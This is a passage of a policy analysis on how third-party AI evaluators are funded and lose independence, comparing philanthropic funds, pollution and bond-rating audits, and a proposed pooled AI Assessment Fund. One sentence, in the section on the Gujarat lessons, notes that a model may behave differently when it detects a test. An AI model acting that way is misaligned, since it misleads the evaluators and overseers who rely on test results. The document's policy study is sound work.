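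The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a better record of continuity than either pooled fund. It has held rounds since at least 2021 and planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026, although $6 million to $12 million of that was for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Its recommenders change from round to round, so none of them can build up lasting power over an applicant, but an organisation that did well one year may face sceptics the next. The fund still depends on the wealth and interest of one man, who also owns shares in Anthropic.

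### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the largest potential funder of the four, is tied to a single developer. The nonprofit controls OpenAI and holds a 26% stake in the company, worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health research and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. The following March it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year across these and other programmes, WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

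Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. In June 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would name the recipients soon. The money covers four areas: defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He did not say how much each area would get, but even a tenth of the total for model safety would exceed the $10 million with which the AI Safety Fund began. The needs he listed included independent institutions to evaluate whether models are safe.

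On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation still listed Zaremba's June essay as its latest news on the programme, so it had apparently not named the recipients four months later. That same day it named 163 community nonprofits that would share $50 million for other purposes (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Until it publishes a similar list for AI resilience, outsiders cannot tell whether it funds people who criticise OpenAI's models.

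In 2024, OpenAI's foundation gave away only $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, where Meridian acted as an intermediary between OpenAI and the researchers. Now the foundation, whose board was almost identical to the company's in 2025, runs its own programme under one of the company's founders. If a grantee found a fault serious enough to delay one of OpenAI's products, the discovery could reduce the value of the stake that funds the foundation's grants. The foundation may still support such work, and it is wealthy enough to do so for decades. But no outside body takes part in choosing what it funds, so grantees would have to rely on the foundation's restraint.

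### Where the donors overlap

A research group that can apply to four funds has fewer than four independent sources of money, because some of the funds share donors. OpenAI and Anthropic each contributed to both pooled funds, and OpenAI's nonprofit now makes its own grants. Tallinn gave to the AI Safety Fund and supplies all the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some grantees also overlap. FAR.AI and SecureBio each received an AI Safety Fund grant in the same year that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended them for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

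The overlap would matter most to a group that had embarrassed one of these donors. If its research had forced OpenAI to withdraw a model, the group could reasonably worry about its chances with the OpenAI Foundation, and somewhat less about the AI Safety Fund, where OpenAI is one of several companies behind the body that chooses grantees. At the Alignment Project, officials and outside reviewers would judge its proposal, though they might know that OpenAI supplied a fifth of the money. Tallinn's recommenders would have no financial reason to mind, and some might be more enthusiastic. If the group had embarrassed Anthropic instead, the OpenAI Foundation would have less reason to object, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund would be spending an Anthropic shareholder's money.

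The Alignment Project looks like the safest choice in both cases, because it has the widest range of donors and none of them picks the projects. But it was closed to applicants in the second half of 2026. A group that needed to pay salaries that autumn would have had to find another donor, possibly one whose models it studied.

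## How does an evaluator lose its independence?

An evaluator may depend on a developer for fees, access to the next model, its staff's future jobs and permission to publish. Any of these dependencies can lead the evaluator to favour the developer, even if nobody lies.

Suppose an honest evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a company's computer network, and the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. The public could still be led to think the result is less serious than it is.

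*Payment* can limit how much testing an evaluator does. The evaluator won the contract with a low price, so it budgeted for 20 attempts when a careful test needed 200. With three successes in 20, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and the developer can call the successes a fluke. Thirty successes in 200 would have narrowed the range to about 10% to 21%. But an evaluator that insists on the larger test may lose the contract to a cheaper competitor.

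*The wish for renewed access* can lead an evaluator to soften its wording. For example, an evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model might write that the current one showed "limited" ability to attack networks, give the 15% success rate in an appendix, and still be able to defend every word.

*Financial and career interests* can affect how staff interpret a result. The lead tester owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there. She studies the three successes and decides that the test network was unrealistically easy. She may be right, but she might not have looked so hard for an excuse if she had no stake in the result.

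*Control over publication* can change what the public reads even if the evaluator's judgment is sound. For example, the evaluator could put the 15% on the first page, and the developer could remove it as confidential.

A developer that controls publication can also choose which honest reports the public sees. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it. The developer hires five evaluators, who work separately, and publishes only the most favorable report. The chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the public would probably read an honest report that misses the flaw.

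### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects an evaluator's independence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which each plant hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

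Everyone involved already distrusted the audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants reported paying, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions and put them under new rules. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the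 least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants still under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

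Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued, since auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit and the colleges found 14% there.

The improvement came from changing the terms of the firms' work, not from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules.

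About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

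### What the Gujarat experiment can tell AI evaluators

The experiment does not show what changing the payer achieves alone. Plants under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, with accuracy pay added in the second year, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Two findings offer clues about accuracy pay and repeat checks, but not about the effect of who pays. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, though this comparison was not randomised. There was also tentative evidence that a recent repeat check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules.

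Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned at random, plants could still have looked for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, auditors could have accepted the higher fee and taken a bribe as well. The experiment therefore supports paying AI evaluators from a common fund only if the developer no longer chooses the evaluator and the evaluator's work is checked.

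The result for firms working under both systems probably carries over best to AI evaluation. It suggests that an evaluator's good reputation doesn't make up for bad terms, because the same people can work carefully for one client and carelessly for another.

Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI evaluations than to pollution measurements. Two teams can measure the same chimney a few days apart and expect similar results. An AI evaluator has to decide which dangers to look for, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A second evaluator could still rerun a sample of the tests on the same saved version of the model. This would expose careless or selective testing, but not a poor choice of tests, because both teams would use the same ones. Paying evaluators for matching the second team's results could do harm, because an evaluator who found a danger that the second team missed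 would appear inaccurate.

The law also gave Gujarat's auditors leverage that most AI evaluators lack, because a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. An AI developer can usually just refuse to admit an assigned evaluator it dislikes.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two largest American agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates to measure the effect of the change, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. An improvement in the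 bonds themselves should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it could not explain a change in the difference between them.

While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

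S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that were likely to bring high fees or had weaker credit, where it had more reason to please the issuer. This makes it more likely that payment was the cause, since a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. But the study covers only one agency's change of fee model, and that change was not randomly assigned.

The effect was smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could compare two agencies and eventually see which borrowers defaulted. An AI evaluator's mistakes may be harder to detect. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model that nobody misuses, readers will never learn that the report was wrong.

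The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers, arguing that this model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often. But ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be too generous. If an agency moved every bond up one category, the ranking would stay the same, but investors would underestimate the risk of every bond.

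Investors who pay for ratings can distort them too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want such bonds to have good ratings because regulators then let them hold less capital in reserve. Evaluators funded by charity may face the opposite pressure to those paid by AI companies, because a donor who gives out of fear of AI may be more interested in alarming results. An evaluator that relied on one such donor would also have a conflict of interest.

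An evaluator that sells other services to the company it evaluates can face more pressure than the evaluation fee alone would create. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and approved accounts that hid large debts until Enron collapsed in 2001. One case cannot prove that the fees caused the audit failure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and put auditors under a new oversight body, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

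Owners can influence a rating agency without being its clients. Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, and two large shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, then held about 23.5% of it together. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more generous ratings than S&P to companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. The larger and longer-lasting the investment, the more generous Moody's was. The study does not establish that either shareholder asked for favourable ratings, and analysts may have given them unprompted because they knew who owned Moody's. An AI evaluator owned by a developer's investors could face the same problem even if it never charged the developer.

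### METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The clearest early case in AI concerns access and publication. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. METR later said these tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and did not provide meaningful oversight, though some readers had taken them for independent audits.

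A non-disclosure agreement covered the whole arrangement. The testers had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and their findings were not formally expected to affect the decision to release the models. The companies also gave METR compute credits to support its research.

The testers could not examine the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which was better at some relevant tasks. They also could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might miss. OpenAI acknowledged in its published account that the testers would need to do both to reach a reliable judgment.

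A reassuring result would have been weak evidence no matter how honest the testers were, and they could not have published an alarming one without permission. METR deserves credit for rejecting the title of auditor, since being mistaken for one improved its reputation. The mistake also improved the companies' reputations, because readers who thought the models had been audited would have trusted them more.

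### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a contract can hide a conflict of interest. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024 without publicly mentioning OpenAI's role. Epoch said that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had solved fewer than 2% of the problems (Fortune, 2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch published a revised paper in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

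OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and the post claimed that most believed only Epoch would use their work.

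Epoch described its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 launch.

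Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on LessWrong. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch AI later said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring them. These accounts are compatible if Epoch could mention a company but not name it, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an unnamed laboratory. On either account, Epoch could have told all the contributors more than it did.

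There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, although he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Several forum users pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by using them to compare versions of a model during development and keeping whichever scored best. Its competitors could not do the same, so a high score from OpenAI would mean less than one from a competitor.

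OpenAI owned the problems because it paid for them, and the contract kept that payment from the public until OpenAI had announced its score. Epoch has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. This addresses the secrecy, but OpenAI's access to the problems depends on what each contract allows. Epoch's separate set of 50 problems does more to protect the results, because Epoch can use it to test a model on problems whose solutions no developer has seen.

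### Being let back in

Direct evidence that evaluators soften their findings is thin, partly because an evaluator that admitted it would damage its own reputation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who was behind two of the state's laws on AI auditors, has given one of the few public accounts. Evaluators told her they "have to be careful" because they wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She asked what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts.

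Her account is second-hand. She didn't name an evaluator or identify an altered report, and some of the carefulness she described may have been only politeness. But the motive she described is easy to believe, because a developer can decline to renew access without giving a reason or breaking a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

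Developers' employees may also become cautious about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026. Two of them blamed their contacts with evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. An evaluator needs staff to believe that talking is safe if it wants frank answers, whatever its contract allows.

### What refusing fees leaves in place

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing money. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, according to CNBC. It now also bans donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In an earlier appeal for funds, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to such gifts, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

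Because METR takes no fees, a developer cannot withhold payment or offer more next time. METR also doesn't need to win contracts by proposing a cheaper test. But it needs developers' permission to study unreleased models and internal records, so it still has a reason to avoid offending them.

An evaluator can also have personal ties to the developers. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR also hires from the same small pool as the developers. A researcher who expects to join a developer in two years has a career interest in its goodwill, even if that developer never pays METR. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise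 will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to restricted within METR itself. The policy covers information about METR's funding and relationships with companies as well as about models. METR can hardly do its work without such rules, which help persuade developers to share secrets. But the rules also mean that a researcher may know something important about a model and be unable to tell a colleague, let alone the public.

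METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, but it does accept free tokens from them. Its claim is accurate if funding means money. How much the tokens weaken METR's independence depends on what it uses them for. Tokens spent on testing the supplier's own model give METR only the access it needs for the test. Tokens spent on general research are closer to income, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. METR uses them for both, and Barnes wrote that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating their models.

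Suppose an evaluator raises $10 million a year and also uses tokens that would cost $4 million at normal prices, half of them from one developer. If that developer provides its tokens as an informal favour, it could withdraw $2 million worth of research support by ending the favour. The evaluator could not turn to a competitor for replacements if it needed that developer's models. To protect itself, it could publish the value of the tokens it gets from each company and pay the normal price for those it uses in general research, perhaps with help from a pooled fund. Developers could also commit to providing a fixed quantity of tokens for several years, regardless of what the evaluator finds.

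### Disclosure, rotation and cooling-off periods

Three common safeguards do not change who supplies an evaluator's money or access. Disclosure makes a conflict of interest known to readers. Rotation replaces the evaluator after a set time. A cooling-off period requires staff to wait some months or years before moving between a developer and its evaluator.

| Route to capture | Disclosure | Rotation | Cooling-off period |
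|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Helps readers discount a finding | Weak if the developer chooses the replacement | No effect |
| Wish for renewed access | Weak, because softened wording is hard to identify | Useful if no developer chooses evaluators by reputation | No effect |
| Financial and career interests | Useful for shares, weaker for private hopes of a job | Limits long friendships | Useful for jobs, no effect on shares |
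| Control over publication | Useful if the evaluator can mark what the developer removed | No effect | No effect |

Disclosure works best when readers know how much to adjust for it. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer history with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors adjusted for this by paying less for those companies' bonds than the ratings alone would have justified. They could do so because they had prices, years of default records and their own money at stake. A legislator who reads that an evaluator received free tokens has no comparable way to judge how much less to trust its report.

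Disclosure also has to come in time, and the FrontierMath contract shows that a payer can prevent this. Evaluators could refuse any contract that hides the payer's name, and state in every report who paid, who could remove material and whether they did. A reader who knows that the developer removed two paragraphs on cyberattacks can at least ask about them.

Mählmann's results also seem to favour rotation, since companies with more reason to mislead or pressure their agency benefited most from a long relationship. But rotation would probably do little in AI while developers choose each replacement. Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Auditors still falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. A firm that had to leave one plant needed another plant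 to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helped. Rotation would also be harder in AI than in pollution auditing, because a new team has to learn a developer's systems before it can test them well, and few teams are qualified.

A cooling-off period that barred an evaluator's staff from joining a developer for a year after testing its models would give them less reason to impress it in the hope of a job. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the rating studies tested this safeguard, and it could worsen METR's difficulty in hiring, because researchers who joined would temporarily give up some of the best-paid jobs in the field. An evaluator could make the ban less of a deterrent by applying it only to companies whose models each person had tested and by paying staff while it lasts. Shares would need a separate rule, such as requiring staff to sell them before starting work, because a tester who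 keeps a former employer's shares still profits from its success after any waiting period ends.

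## How would a common fund pay evaluators?

A common fund would collect money from developers, then choose and pay the evaluators itself. A developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract or punish a strict one by withholding its fee. The Gujarat experiment, in which false reports of compliance fell sharply, included a similar arrangement for pollution auditors.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed such a fund, the AI Assessment Fund. Koivula was then a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates developers' safety policies. SaferAI could conceivably apply for the fund's money.

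### The AI Assessment Fund, step by step

Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings and computers. The fund would therefore grow with the industry, and charities could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

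An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The proposal cited the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before.

The administrator would then decide which evaluators qualified. Candidates would need good internal security and a record in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Evaluators would choose from approved methods, which could change with the technology. Industry, universities and nonprofits would help write these requirements, so developers would have some influence over who could examine them. For example, a security rule that only a large consulting firm could afford to meet would exclude most university teams.

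The fund would select and pay an evaluator for each evaluation. The developer would contribute the same amount whatever the evaluator found. After a set period, the fund would move the evaluator to another developer, much as British rules require listed companies to change their auditors. Rotation should work better here than it did under Gujarat's old rules, because an evaluator would get its next job from the fund.

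Finally, evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie did not explain who would impose these sanctions. Suppose a developer gives its assigned evaluator four days with a model instead of the 20 it needs, and the evaluator complains. A voluntary fund could publish the complaint, which might embarrass the developer. It could also expel the developer, but this would free the company from both the payments and the evaluations. The fund would have more leverage if membership brought benefits developers wanted, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts.

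### What would each company pay?

Koivula and Tlaie wrote that top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. At 0.05% of that spending, each would pay between $9.5 million and $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie considered these amounts comparable to the audit fees of large American companies.

Spending plans have since grown. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon would spend $220 billion that year, and SiliconANGLE put Alphabet's plan at $195 billion to $205 billion. Before those increases, Tom's Hardware had put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $725 billion. The table applies the same rate to these plans and, for comparison, to Anthropic's computing costs.

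| Spending | Amount | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the 2025 proposal | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Highest in the 2025 proposal | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Alphabet, 2026 plan | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Amazon, 2026 plan | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Four largest spenders, earlier 2026 plans | $725 billion | $362.5 million |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure expenses, first nine months of 2026 | about $18.8 billion | about $9.4 million |

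A fund with $362.5 million a year would have about five times what donors promised METR over six months in 2026. Total capital spending is a poor measure of AI development, however, because it includes other things. Amazon's total includes warehouses, as well as data centres that its customers rent to run their own websites. The proposal would count only spending related to general-purpose AI, but its estimate of $10 million to $50 million seems to use the companies' total spending. If a tenth of Amazon's spending went on developing such AI, its contribution would be $11 million instead of $110 million. Company accounts do not normally show this share, so Amazon would have to estimate it and would save money by estimating low.

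The measure also misses computers that a developer rents. Anthropic and OpenAI get much of their computing power from cloud companies, and the rent is a running cost. A levy on capital spending would charge the cloud company that bought the machines and could largely miss the developer that trained a model on them. A company that built its data centres last year and is training its most dangerous model in them this year might also owe very little.

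A levy on the cost of computing for research and training, whether companies own or rent the computers, would follow AI development more closely. An accountant would have to check the figures, and the fund would need a rule for which companies pay. Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals published in June, contains a possible rule. It would place safety duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer just above the research threshold would owe about $500,000 a year.

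Developers could afford much more. In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie considered. Some of that money may not pay for evaluators' work, but a company that can commit this much to one partnership could easily pay its share of a common fund.

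### The fee that pays for the US audit regulator

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and it can fine those firms or bar them from the work. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Most of this comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which rises with their stock-market value. Securities dealers pay a smaller part. Collection is simple because an auditor generally may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue.

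Paying the fee gives a company no vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. Even the largest contributor can't threaten to leave, whereas any voluntary fund has the serious weakness that its contributors can. The PCAOB depends on the government instead. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down rules that had protected its members from dismissal. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate because it broke the rules for budget bills.

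The firms that the PCAOB inspects have also tried to get around its inspections. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. A fund that assigned AI evaluators would have similar confidential information, such as which tests it planned to run on a model, so developers would have a similar reason to hire its staff.

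The PCAOB's fee does not pay for audits, since companies still hire and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the closest equivalent for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It could punish careless evaluators by withdrawing their accreditation, but developers would still decide which evaluators got work.

### Joint payment at the Health Effects Institute

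The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied the effects of vehicle emissions on health since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually supplies half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers supply the other half. The institute has an independent board and two scientific committees. One committee chooses and oversees the research, and the other, which takes no part in that research, reviews the finished work. The institute publishes the results with the reviewers' comments, even when a sponsor dislikes them.

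The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, when the agency wanted stricter limits on fine particles in the air. The agency relied heavily on two studies linking these particles to early death, one by Harvard researchers and one using American Cancer Society data. Industry groups demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute, which got half its core money from an industry that had reason to hope the studies were wrong, arranged for an independent team to examine the private data. In 2000, that team largely confirmed the original findings.

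The institute has lasted more than four decades, probably because both sponsors need it. Manufacturers want research that the regulator will accept, and the regulator wants research that manufacturers will find hard to dismiss. If either withdrew, the other would be paying for results that its opponent could call biased. AI developers would have a similar reason to stay in a fund if a government treated the fund's findings as authoritative.

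Two differences limit the comparison. A study of air pollution can take years, whereas an evaluator may have only days before a model's release. Researchers can also buy a car and measure its exhaust without asking the manufacturer. An AI fund could test released models in much the same way, but it would need both permission and money from the developer to test unreleased ones.

### The plan to assign credit-rating agencies

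In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken to stop banks from choosing who rated their products. The plan covered structured finance, in which a bank bundles loans and sells investors a share of the payments. A new board under the SEC, made up mostly of investor representatives, would have assigned a rating agency to give each product its first rating. The bank would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others.

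Letting banks choose their rating agency did damage. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 crash, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to cooperate would have lost business at once, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

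Negotiators dropped Franken's plan from the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress instead told the SEC to study the problem and then create an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but never adopted the system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for the government's opinion.

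Both objections would apply to an AI fund, but it could answer them at least partly. It could give more work to evaluators whose past findings held up, and each report could include a statement that the fund had not endorsed its conclusions. However, a law that left the assignment of AI evaluators to a later study could easily fail as the ratings proposal did. Sixty-four senators voted for assignment soon after a financial crisis in which ratings had played a large part, and a requirement for further study was still enough to stop it.

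### Who supports a common fund?

Anthropic supports a common fund in principle. In its June framework, it asked governments to fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, and listed a common industry fund among the possible safeguards. It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. As a remedy, it suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. But the framework's basic requirement is that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, so developers would choose their own unless an agency stepped in.

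Anthropic repeated its support for pooled or government funding when it announced its agreement with Accenture in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, wrote that Anthropic is paying directly in the meantime because neither source exists yet. Under the agreement, Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may admit other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

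The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that Anthropic pays directly can meet that standard only if the fee is a small part of its income. A common fund would ease this problem, but Accenture would still have its other ties to Anthropic to protect. Stanciuc noted that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

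Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that governments as well as companies should pool money for evaluators, because the present system risks repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that they can judge the quality of one another's work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose co-authors include staff of several evaluators, is more cautious. It says that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing, but it recommends no payment model because there is so little evidence on which one works.

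No fund of this kind appears to have opened by early December 2026. The AI Safety Fund has paid for research by evaluators, but it does not assign them to developers. Anthropic could test its own proposal without waiting for a law or its competitors. A tenth of its planned $1 billion would give an independent administrator $20 million a year, more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. Anthropic would then have to admit whichever evaluators the administrator chose.

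### Control, free riders and competition law

The largest contributors might control the fund. If three developers paid $100 million, $50 million and $10 million, and votes were proportional to contributions, the largest would win every vote. Giving each developer one vote would prevent this, but all three might still prefer a lenient evaluator. A safer rule would give contributors no votes, as the PCAOB does. The largest contributor could still threaten to stop paying, which would cost the fund 62.5% of its income. Developers could weaken that threat by agreeing to give several years' notice before leaving, and a compulsory levy would remove it.

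Free riders are harder to deal with. If five developers each pay $20 million and one leaves, it saves that money but can still use the fund's published test methods and benefit from any public confidence the fund creates. The companies most likely to stay out may also be the ones that most need testing. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described Meta, Mistral and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside evaluators. A fund could respond by testing the released models of companies that don't contribute, through ordinary accounts if necessary. Those companies would then gain less by staying out, but the fund still couldn't test their unreleased models.

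Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and developers might use a common fund to exchange release dates or agree on what to spend. Koivula and Tlaie believed that an independent nonprofit, with input from outside the industry, would help with this problem. It should prevent the exchange of secrets if each developer gives its dates and spending figures only to the administrator. It would do less to stop the fund, as almost the only buyer of evaluations, from holding down evaluators' fees, or to stop its eligibility rules from shutting out an evaluator that every developer disliked. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a fee scale set by people with no ties to developers would reduce both risks. A law that created the fund could also specify what developers were allowed to agree on.

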